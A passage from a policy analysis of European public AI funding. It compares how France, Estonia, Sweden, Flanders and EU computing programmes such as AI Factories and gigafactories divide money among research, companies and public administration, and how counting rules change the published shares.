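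Letier and colleagues see organisation as a major obstacle. Each administration develops AI with its own limited money and skills, and several ministries have separately built similar general-purpose assistants. Digital departments usually lead the projects without much involvement from senior management, so nobody adapts the work to the new tool. The inspectors recommend a multi-year budget for shared computing and software. Estonian public bodies that have developed AI report similar problems, but they name poor data quality most often, at 80 per cent, while 65 per cent name funding and 60 per cent a lack of technical knowledge.

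Some AI use costs the French state nothing. In a 2025 survey by a union of senior local-government managers, 40 per cent of local-government employees used AI tools without official approval. This puts confidential data at risk, so the inspectors want every public employee to have access to a secure assistant. DINUM's version was still limited to 10,000 testers. If the government follows this advice, it will spend more on AI for administration even where employees use AI no more than before, because it will be paying for use that was previously hidden.

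### Administrations as first customers

Many governments want public bodies to buy AI from domestic or European companies to help them grow. The European Committee of the Regions, in *Euroopa tehisintellekti tegevuskava*, urges the Commission to support pilot projects in public administrations to spread "AI made in Europe". Partnerships with companies were the third most common type of measure in the comparison by van Noordt and colleagues. Italy, for instance, proposed regular calls for start-ups that could solve problems in its administration.

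A young company struggles to find its first customer because buyers want to see that its product works elsewhere. A public body can take the risk of buying an unproven product. The company gets income and a reference, and the public body gets a system made for its needs. Unlike a grant, a purchase also tests whether anyone wants the product.

However, the best product for an administration may come from somewhere else. EU procurement law generally prevents public bodies from preferring a domestic bidder to one from another member state. A public body also needs people who understand AI so that it can judge what a start-up is offering. Van Noordt and colleagues warn that some governments rely on companies for solutions without investing enough in these skills.

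Public bodies often use American AI products. In the Estonian survey, 35 of 48 organisations were using or had used ChatGPT, 17 Microsoft's Copilot and ten Bürokratt. Some of this use may have been free, so the figures don't show where the money went. But they suggest that products bought under a first-customer policy would have to compete with ones civil servants already know.

When an agency buys an AI system from a company, it makes more sense to classify the spending by what the administration would have paid anyway than by who receives the money. The company is always the recipient, so sorting by recipient would count nearly all public IT spending as company support, including the purchase of ordinary laptops. Suppose an agency needs a system that searches its archives. An established supplier charges €300,000, but the agency pays a domestic start-up €400,000 for an equally good one.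 Then €300,000 is money for administration and the extra €100,000 is support for the company. If both charge €300,000, the start-up gets no subsidy, however useful the contract is to it.

This test has two problems. A first customer often buys something that nobody else sells yet, so there is no market price to compare against. And if the agency never uses the system, the administration has gained nothing, whatever the officials intended. In doubtful cases it is best to count the purchase under administration, since a public body chose it for its own work, and to note separately that the money went to a company.

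Sorting the money by recipient can noticeably change a national total. The Estonian ministry names experienced private suppliers as one of the public sector's strengths, so companies probably receive much of the €12 million for AI projects in public bodies. If they received all of it, sorting by recipient would reduce the administration's share of the €85 million plan from 49 to 35 per cent.

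## Money for research

Research money is easier to trace than money for public administration, because governments usually award it in competitions and name the winners. But it is hard to decide which research money counts as AI money, because universities and public institutes have funded AI work from their ordinary budgets since long before any national strategy existed.

Research money in a strategy comes in four main forms:

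- An institute receives a large grant for several years and divides it between staff, equipment and projects.
- A chair is money for one named researcher, mainly to hire assistants and doctoral students. If the researcher already has a permanent job, the university gains no new professor.
- A doctoral place pays a student's salary, usually for three years.
- A project grant pays a team to work on a defined question and ends with the project.

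France has used all four, and its accounts are more detailed than those of Germany or Spain. The French national audit office, the Cour des comptes, reported on the research part of the AI strategy in April 2023 and on the whole strategy in November 2025. The second report, *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, gives planned and committed money by purpose and, for the second phase, payments as well.

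### AI research outside the strategy

France's national research agency, the ANR, runs open calls in which researchers propose their own topics. Since 2018 these calls have funded 720 AI projects for a total of €340 million, an average of about €470,000 each. This money is not part of the national AI strategy, although the ANR also manages most of the strategy's research schemes. The strategy's accounts can therefore include one ANR grant and leave out another for similar work.

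Ordinary salaries are probably a larger omission. More than 4,000 French researchers work on AI. If half of them are public employees who cost €70,000 a year each, their pay would come to €140 million a year, more than half of what the state committed per year in the strategy's first phase. A small research budget in a strategy therefore doesn't show that a country does little AI research.

The first phase of the strategy drew mainly on existing programmes, including the state's general investment programmes and a fund for modernising public services. The government redirected money from them so that it could announce the strategy quickly and without creating new schemes. Some of the money it announced for AI would probably have gone to AI anyway.

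### 2018–2022: research grows, support for the economy shrinks

President Macron announced the strategy in March 2018, following the Villani report. It was supposed to cover research and higher education, open data, the economic sectors that AI would affect most, and ethics. SCAI's *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023), a notice from Sorbonne University's AI centre about the first audit, gives the initial budget as €1,527 million of public money. The state ended up committing about €1,272 million:

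| Purpose | Planned | Committed | Share of commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | €445 million | €588 million | 46% |
| Defence and security | €410 million | €366 million | 29% |
| Public services and data | €154 million | €204 million | 16% |
| Economy | €390 million | €114 million | 9% |
| Higher education, except doctorates | €128 million | €0 | 0% |
| Total | €1,527 million | €1,272 million | 100% |

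The auditors describe the committed amounts as approximate. The ministries had kept no complete record and had great difficulty reconstructing one. The auditors could not establish any reliable figure for private contributions, though the government had announced several.

Research received 32 per cent more than planned, while the economy received 71 per cent less. But a large part of the extra research money was for work with companies. Two networks of applied research institutes spent about €160 million on such partnerships, four times the forecast. That implies a forecast of about €40 million, so these partnerships could account for about €120 million of the €143 million increase.

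The institutes received the €160 million, but companies were supposed to benefit from the results. If we count this money as funding for companies rather than research, the strategy looks much less one-sided, with research's share of the total falling from 46 to 34 per cent and companies' share rising from 9 to 22 per cent.

How we count defence makes an even bigger difference to the shares. The armed forces ministry managed its part of the strategy on its own and spent the money on a data platform, which military intelligence now uses, and on projects with public research bodies. Without defence, research makes up 65 per cent of the remaining €906 million. If we count the ministry as part of public administration, which it legally is, administration reaches 45 per cent, almost level with research.

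Part of the €204 million for public services and data was also meant to support research. About €80 million went to the Health Data Hub, a platform meant to give medical researchers and AI developers access to health records. The platform has worked at reduced capacity, largely because of a dispute over storing the records with an American cloud company. About €80 million more supported 46 AI projects in public administration, including one that removes names from court decisions. The auditors found the projects interesting but isolated.

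The best-known part of the French research programme is the four 3IA institutes, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur, which have 150 chairs between them. The state also funded 43 chairs elsewhere, about 300 doctoral contracts and roughly 100 theses that students write in companies. An international jury chose the institutes in April 2019, but they only really started work in 2021. Inria, the national computer science institute, estimates that in four years they brought together more than 500 researchers and funded almost 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. This estimate is not independent, because Inria coordinates the research part of the strategy.

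### 2022–2025: a strategy for the economy that mostly pays for research

In November 2021 the government announced a second phase, which was meant to turn scientific strength into economic success. The state would pay €1.5 billion of the planned €2.1 billion, and partners the rest. Budget cuts later reduced the state's share to €1,055 million. The government also had to find money for generative AI, which it hadn't considered in 2021. It later described the phase's main aim as spreading AI through the economy.

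All of the state's money for this phase comes from France 2030, a €54 billion investment plan for industry and innovation. This made the money easier to follow than in the first phase. The table shows its use up to 30 June 2025:

| Purpose | Budget | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | €687.9 million | €525.4 million | €136.3 million |
| AI in devices, energy-saving and trustworthy AI | €221.0 million | €185.0 million | €95.3 million |
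| Generative AI | €136.2 million | €109.2 million | €50.2 million |
| Adoption of AI by companies | €10.0 million | €10.0 million | €7.5 million |
| Total | €1,055.2 million | €829.6 million | €289.3 million |

Although the strategy had a new aim, research and higher education had 65 per cent of the budget, the same share that research had of civilian money in the first phase. Only 1 per cent was for helping companies adopt AI.

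The four categories hide some of the money for companies, though, because the two middle rows also contain grants to firms that develop AI. They contain some research money as well. Sorting the individual schemes by who mainly receives or uses the money gives a rough division:

| Group | Budget | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research | €582 million | 55% |
| Companies | €211 million | 20% |
| Training | €200 million | 19% |
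| Public bodies | €55 million | 5% |
| Test facilities for AI products | €7 million | 1% |

Research here includes €50 million for a public supercomputer and its support engineers. The public bodies are a new AI safety institute and about a dozen local authorities testing AI for environmental purposes. Several of these classifications are debatable. For instance, the research clusters also train students, and some grants in the company row go to projects with academic partners.

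By this count, companies' share rose from 9 per cent of the first phase's commitments to 20 per cent of the second phase's budget. Nearly all of that money went to firms that make AI or chips. France 2030 generally supports suppliers of technology rather than its users, and the one exception in the AI strategy was IA Booster, a consulting programme for small and medium-sized companies. The government cut the programme's budget from €25 million to €10 million in 2023, reasoning that successful French AI start-ups would do more to spread the technology.

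A consultation under the programme costs €13,000, of which the public investment bank Bpifrance pays half, according to the Senate report *L'entreprise 5.0* (Michallet and Garnier, 2026). €10 million therefore covers Bpifrance's half of about 1,500 consultations, or about one for every hundred of France's 159,000 small and medium-sized companies. About 700 firms had started the first consultation by the time of the audit, and 120 had gone on to the second. The national coordinator's office itself considers the programme's impact limited.

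#### Nine research clusters

The largest scheme, at €360 million, pays for nine "IA Clusters", university centres for AI research and teaching. They include the four 3IA institutes. Grants range from €20 million for Rennes to €75 million for Université Paris Sciences et Lettres.

The government first promised €450 million over seven years, then cut this to €360 million over five. The auditors describe this as a 20 per cent reduction, which is correct for the total, but the yearly average rose from €64 million to €72 million. The universities have two fewer years to use the money, so a doctoral student who needs three years of funding has to start by the beginning of the third year instead of the fifth.

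Each cluster also had to find private money worth at least 20 per cent of its grant, and most found far more. Companies promised about €210 million in total, or 58 cents for each public euro. We calculated this by applying the percentages in the auditors' list to the grants. The Paris-Saclay and Côte d'Azur clusters account for 42 per cent of the private money but receive only 11 per cent of the state's. The partners include foreign companies such as Meta, whose French subsidiary supports one of the Paris clusters, and Huawei, which supports Grenoble.

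The clusters mostly use their grants for temporary jobs. The auditors think such competitions can't sustain degree programmes, which need permanent professors. The government designed a separate €40 million scheme to deal with this, which would fund chairs only where a university creates permanent posts, but it had committed none of the money by mid-2025.

#### Why the research share is smaller in payments

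Research and higher education make up 65 per cent of the second phase's budget, 63 per cent of commitments and 47 per cent of payments. All three percentages come from the same accounts on the same day.

The difference is mainly due to what the money buys. Equipment and industrial subsidies are paid out quickly. The state had already paid €50 million for a European chip project and almost €40 million for the supercomputer, together 31 per cent of all payments. Research money mostly goes to salaries, which are paid monthly. The state also made its first commitments to the clusters only in November 2024, three years after announcing the scheme, and had paid them €61 million by June 2025. The research share of payments should therefore rise over the next few years even if policy does not change.

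The auditors report that 35 per cent of the committed money had been paid out overall. Payments amounted to 27 per cent of the €1,055 million budget and 19 per cent of the €1.5 billion the state first announced. Germany had paid out 39 per cent of its announced total by March 2024, but its programme had been running for longer.

AI spending in the rest of France 2030 is harder to isolate. By the end of 2024 the state had committed €3.4 billion to AI across the whole plan, or about 6 per cent of the plan's €54 billion. This official estimate includes AI projects that belong to other strategies. The wider plan also funds technologies that AI depends on, such as cloud computing, electronics and nuclear energy. The auditors had payment details only for the AI strategy, and even those figures did not fully agree between agencies.

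### From 2025: companies come first

The government announced a third phase in February 2025, just before the Paris summit at which Macron presented €109 billion in mostly private pledges. In July it added a plan called *Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI"). The government wants all large French groups, 80 per cent of small and medium-sized firms and half of the very small ones to use AI by 2030. Companies are to receive subsidised consultations again, and the state will guarantee some of their loans.

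The auditors mention five measures in the new phase with a sum attached, worth €335 million in total:

- €100 million for ambitious joint projects between public researchers and companies
- €100 million for French cloud services, which was already in the state's cloud strategy
- €70 million for computing capacity, also from the cloud strategy
- €40 million for the chairs that the government postponed from the second phase
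- €25 million for chips and related software

Only the first and last look new, and together they total €125 million. The auditors also mention that Bpifrance is to support the AI sector with €10 billion by 2029, but much of this will presumably be investment that the bank hopes to recover.

In November 2025 the auditors judged the amounts announced for the third phase to be far smaller than those for the first two. This may no longer be true. In June 2026 the government announced another €655 million for AI through the France 2030 investment plan, according to Valentin's parliamentary question. That is 62 per cent of the second phase's budget. It is unclear how many years this money will cover or how much of it will go to research.

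### Why the published totals differ

Official sources give at least four totals for the French strategy. The OECD reports €1.85 billion for the first phase and €4 billion for the second. The press file *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle, 2025) puts the government's investment in AI research and technology since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion. Michallet and Garnier give €2.4 billion for the first two phases.

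The auditors' figures explain most of the differences:

| Total | What it most likely contains |
|---|---|
| €1.85 billion (OECD, first phase) | The strategy's budget plus part of some general programmes |
| €4 billion (OECD, second phase) | About €1 billion for the strategy and €3 billion from other sources |
| More than €2.5 billion (government, since 2018) | The planned budgets of both phases |
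| €2.4 billion (Senate, 2018–2025) | Commitments from the first phase and the planned budget of the second |

The first OECD figure is €323 million higher than the initial plan and €578 million higher than what the state committed. The auditors attribute the largest gaps of this kind to general programmes, because officials had to decide how much of each programme to count as part of the AI strategy. The second OECD figure includes €250 million a year for the strategy over four years. This adds up to €1 billion, which matches the revised budget. The other €3 billion probably comes mostly from other parts of France 2030, where the state had committed €3.4 billion to AI by the end of 2024. It may also include money from partners, as the €2.1 billion announced in 2021 did.

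The two planned budgets, €1,527 million and €1,055 million, add up to €2.58 billion, which fits the government's figure. If the government calculated it this way, "invested" is the wrong word, because the figure is for planned spending. The Senate's total is the sum of €1.3 billion and €1.1 billion, both rounded up. Without rounding, it would be €2.33 billion.

None of these totals is actual spending. Commitments from both phases came to about €2.1 billion by June 2025, which happens to be the amount the government announced for the second phase alone. The auditors do not report how much was paid out in the first phase, but even if the state paid everything it committed in that phase, it had spent at most €1.56 billion on the two phases by mid-2025, well under half of the OECD's figure for the second phase.

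### The auditors' verdict and the ministry's answer

In their first report the auditors concluded that the emphasis on research had kept France from falling behind. They also thought that four years of funding was too short for the institutes, and that the government had gradually stopped tracking results. By late 2025 the government had fully carried out four of their seven recommendations, including clearer roles for the research centres. It had only partly followed the advice to publish a single budget document for AI policy, and no document yet covers all state spending on AI.

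The second report is also positive about research. France now has more than 1,000 AI start-ups, twice as many as in 2021, and rose from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. This rise is weak evidence that the strategy succeeded, because most of the second phase's research money had not reached the laboratories by then, and a country's AI research does not improve by eight places in a year. If public money contributed, it was more likely money from the first phase, and private investment in firms such as Mistral may have mattered more.

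The auditors also describe a case where research money produced good science but not a product. BigScience, a French-led project, developed the language model BLOOM, which performed about as well as GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. But no one brought together companies and enough money to turn it into a product like ChatGPT, and more research funding alone would not have changed that.

The Cour des comptes lists several areas that the government neglected in both phases:

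- **Training.** The first phase spent nothing on higher education outside doctorates. The government also cancelled a planned €77 million research programme on digital education after two years of preparation. An official review in July 2025 estimated that universities would need €300–500 million over five years to adapt to AI, and no budget provides for this.
- **Companies that use AI.** The expected rapid spread of AI through the economy did not happen.
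- **Public administration.** From 2023 the strategy contained no money for AI in public services. The €53.6 million that ministries and agencies committed in 2023–2025 must therefore have come from other budgets.

In a written answer to Michallet and Garnier in April 2026, the ministry for AI agreed that AI was spreading too slowly through the economy. It defended the earlier focus on research as essential groundwork but argued that direct support for companies must now have priority.

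The ministry also wrote that two thirds of the money in the earlier phases had gone to research and higher education. This figure probably excludes defence, since the share is 65 per cent without defence and 55 per cent (€1,276 million of €2,327 million) with it.

The auditors and the ministry agree that companies have been neglected, but they don't fully agree on the remedy. The auditors warn against assuming that research needs no further support. They want universities to receive stable funding over several years instead of entering one competition after another, and they also want more money for companies and training. The government can't do all of this unless the total budget grows, and the ministry's answer suggests that research would get less than the auditors want.

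The ministry has a reasonable case, since private investors already fund much AI research, and a company with no AI skills gets little from a new institute. But the money for companies would have to work better than IA Booster did. The strategy also lacked continuity, with no national coordinator from July 2025 to March 2026, just as the third phase was starting.

### Sweden: a private foundation as a major funder

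In Sweden, a large part of AI research funding comes from the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, endowed by one of the country's leading business families. The 2018 Swedish strategy mentions a donation of SEK 1 billion (about €100 million) from the foundation.

The donation, from a single private donor, comes to a little over €9 per inhabitant, compared with about €8.60 for France's entire commitment to AI research in the first phase of its strategy. The donation may cover a longer period than the five years of the French programme, so the yearly figures could differ.

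Such a donor can distort the public research share. In this invented example, two countries of the same size spend the same amount on AI, and their laboratories, companies and authorities receive identical sums:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Public money for research | €100 million | €30 million |
| Foundation money for research | €0 | €70 million |
| Public money for companies | €60 million | €60 million |
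| Public money for administration | €40 million | €40 million |
| Research share of public money | 50% | 23% |
| Companies' share of public money | 30% | 46% |

Country B's laboratories are as well funded as country A's, and its companies receive no extra money, even though country B seems to neglect research and favour companies. Its government may have chosen to spend less on AI research because a foundation was already paying for it.

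Counting the foundation's money as public would correct the research share but create other errors. The government didn't raise this money and can't redirect it to hospitals or schools. If the foundation stops funding AI, the government has to replace €70 million or let the research shrink. It is better to report both the research share of public money, which shows what the government chose to fund, and the share of all money, which shows what researchers have to work with.

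Neither share can currently be calculated for Sweden, because the government has no dedicated AI budget to compare with the donation. Foundation-funded research also relies on public money that appears in no AI budget. A university that accepts a donated chair usually provides the office and laboratory, and often pays the professor's basic salary.

France has the same problem to a lesser degree. Companies have promised about 37 per cent of the €570 million for the nine clusters, and a research share calculated from public money alone excludes all of that contribution.

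## Computing centres shared by researchers, companies and administrations

In its 2019 strategy, the Dutch government listed €18 million for a supercomputer. The machine was for researchers, so the money is easy to classify as research funding, although Foffano and colleagues filed it under "innovation". Governments now pay for much larger centres where researchers, companies and public administrations share the same processors. Dividing that money among the three groups requires a rule, and different rules give very different results.

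### Who pays for an AI Factory

An AI Factory is a supercomputing centre equipped for AI, with staff who help people use it. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a partnership set up in 2018 to buy and run supercomputers, supports 19 of them. Its money comes from three EU programmes, member states and, for some equipment, private partners, according to Open Future.

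EuroHPC JU selected seven AI Factory sites in December 2024, six in March 2025 and six in October 2025. The first seven involve €1.5 billion of EU and national money, an average of about €214 million per site. That is twelve times the price of the Dutch supercomputer, though an AI Factory also provides services and support. The Commission was aiming for up to €10 billion of EU, national and private investment in supercomputers and AI Factories combined for 2021–2027.

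Governments differ in where they record their own spending on public computing. Spain's AI strategy includes a €90 million upgrade of MareNostrum 5, a EuroHPC machine, and France's includes a €50 million supercomputer. Germany's €62.5 million a year for university computing, however, also serves subjects other than AI.

Researchers, companies and public bodies can apply for time on EuroHPC machines through access calls, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). AI Factories also give start-ups and smaller companies free support. A company can therefore benefit from a national contribution without receiving money, even if it is in another country.

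### One centre, four research shares

Suppose a university owns an AI centre that cost €200 million. The funders reserve 50 per cent of the computing time for researchers, 35 per cent for companies and 15 per cent for public administration. In the first year, researchers use 45 per cent of the total time, companies 12 per cent and administrations 3 per cent. The other 40 per cent goes unused.

| Rule for dividing the cost | Research | Companies | Administration | Idle |
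|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | €200 million (100%) | €0 | €0 | – |
| Allotted time | €100 million (50%) | €70 million (35%) | €30 million (15%) | – |
| Actual use, ignoring idle time | €150 million (75%) | €40 million (20%) | €10 million (5%) | – |
| Actual use, with idle time shown | €90 million (45%) | €24 million (12%) | €6 million (3%) | €80 million (40%) |

The third row splits the cost in proportion to the hours actually used. Researchers accounted for 45 of every 60 hours used, so their share of the cost is 75 per cent.

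How a large centre is classified can change research's share of a whole strategy's spending. If the same country spends another €200 million on AI, half of it on research, research makes up 75 per cent of the €400 million total when the centre is classified by owner and 50 per cent when it is classified by allotted time.

Classifying a shared centre's funding by owner is the easiest method but the least informative, because it leaves out every user except the owner. The computing time allotted to each group is a better basis for comparing plans, since funders set it in advance. Actual use is better for judging results, but a single year of data can mislead, because companies and ministries may need time to learn what they can do with a supercomputer, while many researchers already have programs ready to run.

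Even with complete usage records, some hours are hard to classify. Suppose a third of the researchers' hours in this example go to joint projects meant to help companies. Sorting by beneficiary then lowers research's share in the third row from 75 to 50 per cent and raises companies' share from 20 to 45 per cent, with no change in how the machine is used.

### Gigafactories: €30 billion, with €1 billion secured from the EU

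AI gigafactories are meant to be several times larger than AI Factories, and companies will build and run them. In February 2025 the Commission wanted €20 billion for the first four or five. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC JU opened a tender for up to seven, with a headline figure of €30 billion. The total is higher mainly because there are more sites, as the cost per site has hardly changed.

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the seven sites into two sizes. The chip numbers in this table are minimums, expressed as equivalents of NVIDIA's H100 processor.

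| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Chips in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money for expansion, per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The EU has therefore secured €1 billion for the first phase, with €400 million for the medium sites and €600 million for the large ones. Member states must at least match this amount. Another €4 billion for expansion depends on the EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034, which member states have not yet agreed. If the EU pays the full €5 billion and the states match it, public money comes to €10 billion. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* gives the same public total and at least €20 billion of private investment,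 which together make up the €30 billion.

The EU's secured funding is about 3 per cent of the headline figure, or 7 per cent if the minimum national matching funds are included. The €10 billion of public money is easy to confuse with the €10 billion target for supercomputers and AI Factories, which covers different years and includes private contributions. Open Future points out that a third figure, €4.12 billion, is the ceiling for the EU's whole contribution to EuroHPC JU, not a gigafactory budget.

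The secured money also buys less computing power than the name "gigafactory" suggests. JUPITER in Germany, Europe's most powerful AI Factory, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100 chips, and a medium gigafactory needs only slightly more in its first phase. It becomes three times as large as JUPITER only after the expansion, for which the EU has no money yet.

The full €10 billion is doubtful because the EU's contribution is also limited to 17 per cent of a site's spending on computing equipment, excluding building and running costs. For the EU to pay the maximum of €1 billion for a large site, the equipment would have to cost about €5.9 billion. EuroHPC JU estimates the investment at €4–5 billion or more per gigafactory. Unless the large sites cost much more than the lower end of that estimate, the EU will pay less than the maximum, and the states' matching share could be lower too.

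### A guarantee to buy computing time

When the EU and a government fund an AI Factory, they help pay for a public machine. In the gigafactory tender, they promise to buy computing time instead. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), EU law also allowed them to contribute to the sites directly.

The winning companies pay for construction and operation. They have up to 18 months after signing the contract to get the site running, and it has to pass a technical audit. The EU and the states then pay for their share of the computing time in instalments over five years, at a price agreed in advance. If a company signs in spring 2027 and uses the full 18 months, the first payment is due in autumn 2028 and the last in 2033. Until the first payment, the €1 billion is committed but unspent.

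A public promise to buy computing time can help a company before any money is paid, because a bank is more willing to lend for a data centre that already has a customer for the next five years. In return, EuroHPC JU expects bidders to offer large discounts. The public may, however, buy more time than it needs. If the EU and a member state together buy €200 million of time at a medium site and public users fill only 60 per cent of it, the other €80 million benefits only the operator, unless the public buyers can pass the unused time on to other users.

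EuroHPC JU divides the computing time it buys by type of service, which comes close to a split between users. At medium sites, half of the time in the first contract is for platforms on which people develop their own AI models, and half is for ready-made AI services. At large sites, 60 per cent is for development platforms and 40 per cent for ready-made services. Weighted by the EU's secured money, the overall split is 56 per cent for development platforms and 44 per cent for ready-made services, assuming that the money divides in the same way as the time. The buyers can adjust the mix by up to 10 per cent in the first contract and more freely later.

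The 56 per cent for platforms cannot all be counted as research, because the tender describes them as particularly relevant to scientists, but also to AI developers and data scientists, many of whom work for companies. The 44 per cent for ready-made services is aimed at both public administrations and smaller companies. A ministry could use one to search documents, and a furniture maker could use one to translate its catalogue. The division covers only the time that public authorities buy. The operator can sell the rest to commercial customers, including large American cloud companies.

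If we sort spending by recipient, AI Factories therefore raise the share that goes to research, and gigafactories raise the share that goes to companies. A government that gives €100 million to a university's AI Factory and spends €100 million on time at a gigafactory appears to divide its money equally between research and companies, even though the same researchers, firms and ministries could be using both facilities.

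### What the states have pledged

Eighteen member states have joined the purchase, including all the largest ones, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call*. The nine missing from its list are Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia. The joint purchasing agreement includes a financial commitment from each state, but the amounts are unclear because the annex meant to show them was still empty in the specifications dated 28 July.

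Some of the national money was evidently not ready by the autumn. On 22 October 2026, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none. The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence that companies had lost interest, because bidders often submit large tenders at the last moment.

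On 5 November the deadline for medium sites moved again, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says this was done so that all member states could complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December. That date has now passed, but it is unclear how many bids arrived. In *Sliby vs. realita*, Sedlák blames bureaucracy for delaying Czechia's own gigafactory.

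Under EuroHPC JU guidance, a state that has not yet adopted its budget can make a provisional commitment but must confirm it six weeks before bids close. If that rule applies to the new date, governments that want a medium site have until 24 December 2026 to confirm.

Several states can also share a gigafactory. Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton plan to bid for one spread over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. The states can then combine their contributions to match the EU's. Where only one site is full-sized, the EU divides its payment between the sites in proportion to their chips. For example, if a large project starts with 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 in another, the EU spends €160 million of its €200 million on computing time in the first country and €40 million in the second.

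### Should this money count as part of a national AI strategy?

The best reason to include spending on shared computing centres is that much other AI spending depends on it. A doctoral student with a salary but no processors can't train a large model, and neither can a start-up with a small grant. If computing centres were excluded, a strategy that funds them would appear to spend less than one that leaves researchers to rent computing from their project grants, even if both cost the same. High-performance computing is also one of the few areas where the OECD found notable cross-border cooperation on AI, so leaving it out would hide some of the spending that European coordination has influenced most.

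The main objection is that the same money can be counted twice. A government can include the full €200 million cost of a centre in its national strategy, while the EU counts its own contribution to the same centre. The problem is worse with gigafactories, because a government could present a €4 billion site as part of its AI strategy after promising to buy €100 million of computing time there. Most of the €4 billion would be private investment, like the money companies have pledged for data centres in France.

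A shared centre can also distort the breakdown of a small AI budget. A state that alone matches the EU's first-phase funding for a medium site pays €20 million a year for five years. This is 3–4 per cent of the yearly AI budget that Germany reported to the OECD, but more than four times Denmark's. If Denmark made such a payment and counted it as company support, its strategy would appear to fund mainly companies, even if civil servants and researchers used all the computing time.

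Spending on shared computing centres belongs in a total of what a government spends on AI, as long as the total includes only the government's own contribution and counts it only in the years when the government pays. In the division between companies, public administration and research, shared computing is better kept as a separate item until the centres' operators publish who has used the machines.

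## How the three shares compare across countries

Governments divide their AI money under different headings. Germany's figures go by purpose, Estonia's by policy area and France's by a mixture of purpose and programme. To compare the shares, we have to sort the money again with the same rules for every country:

1. Take one package and one period per country, so that money carried over into the next strategy doesn't count twice.
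2. Sort the money by recipient: companies, public administration, or research bodies, including universities and colleges.
3. Put everything else in a fourth column, such as public information, defence and sums that nobody can trace.
4. Sort the same money again by beneficiary, going by the purpose the government states.

The totals used to calculate the shares include the fourth column, because leaving it out would assume that the unassigned money divides in the same way as the assigned money, and there is no evidence for this. For Germany, leaving out the €391 million that the government could not clearly assign would raise the research share from 49 to 66 per cent.

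### Flanders: one plan, two leading groups

Belgium has no dedicated national AI budget, and its regions run their own AI plans. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of just under seven million people, has a plan with an unusually detailed budget.

The Flemish government announced in September 2018 that about €30 million of its extra innovation money for 2019 would go to AI, according to Departement EWI (2023), the region's department for the economy, science and innovation. It approved the plan in March 2019. The budget note, Vlaamse Regering's *Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (2019), lists the amounts line by line. This table groups the lines by who receives the money and whom it is meant to help:

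| Purpose | € million a year | Recipient | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research programme | 12.185 | Universities and research centres | Research |
| Awareness, coaching and group programmes | 3.000 | Business service providers | Companies |
| Projects at colleges | 2.000 | Colleges | Smaller companies |
| Support for sectors and business networks | 6.000 | Mostly intermediaries | Companies |
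| Research and development projects | 4.000 | Companies, some with research partners | Companies |
| Ethics centre and courses in higher education | 1.750 | Universities and colleges | Other |
| Schools, workplace training and public information | 3.065 | Various | Other |
| Total | 32.000 | | |

The lines add up to €32 million, although the note reserves only €30 million. The reason is unclear, but later descriptions of the plan use €32 million. For 2019, the note transfers permission to commit €30 million but to pay out only €14.6 million, so the plan would have looked half spent after its first year even if it had run exactly as intended.

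Research bodies receive 50 per cent of the €32 million, companies 13 per cent, and others 38 per cent. If the money is instead classified by who benefits from it, 47 per cent goes to companies, 38 per cent to research and 15 per cent to other purposes.

The order changes when spending is classified by recipient instead of beneficiary, because the Flemish government mostly helps companies by funding other organisations. The €9 million for service providers, clusters and other intermediaries moves from companies to the fourth column, and the €2 million for colleges moves from companies to research bodies.

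A more recent grant is harder to classify. The Flemish government is giving its five universities €10 million to develop a framework for AI in education, according to Belga's *Flemish universities to develop AI framework for education*. The grant is research money if classified by who receives it, but if classified by who benefits, it is money for schools, which some people would count as public administration.

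The 2019 plan has no budget line for public administration. The Flemish government supports AI in its own services through other programmes, including one that pays half the cost of innovative public purchases.

The government also expected to spend less on business networks and more on ICON projects, which turn research results into solutions for companies. An indicative table in the budget note shows ICON funding rising from €1.5 million in 2019 to €6 million in 2021. If that happened, more of the company money went to companies and their research partners, and less to intermediaries.

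#### What Flanders spent

*De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues, 2023) reports that the research programme of the Flemish AI plan received about €55 million over 2019–2023. Staff accounted for 73 per cent of this, overheads for 22 per cent and other running costs for 5 per cent. For the other two parts of the plan, the evaluation gives only the money available, about €15 million a year for companies and €5 million for supporting measures.

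If Flanders had used all the available money for five years, the total would have been €155 million, with 35 per cent going to research. But the evaluators found that companies had underused two schemes, the ICON calls for AI and a growth subsidy for smaller firms, so research's share of the money used was probably higher. If a third of the company money had remained unspent, for example, research's share would have been 42 per cent.

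The evaluators think that most Flemish companies were not yet digitally advanced enough to adopt AI. A regional survey showed hardly any increase in AI use between 2021 and 2022, although one year is too short to judge the plan. *Flemish Policy Plan AI* (2025) reports that the government had also reserved the money for companies within existing support schemes. Some of the supported AI projects might have received money from those schemes anyway.

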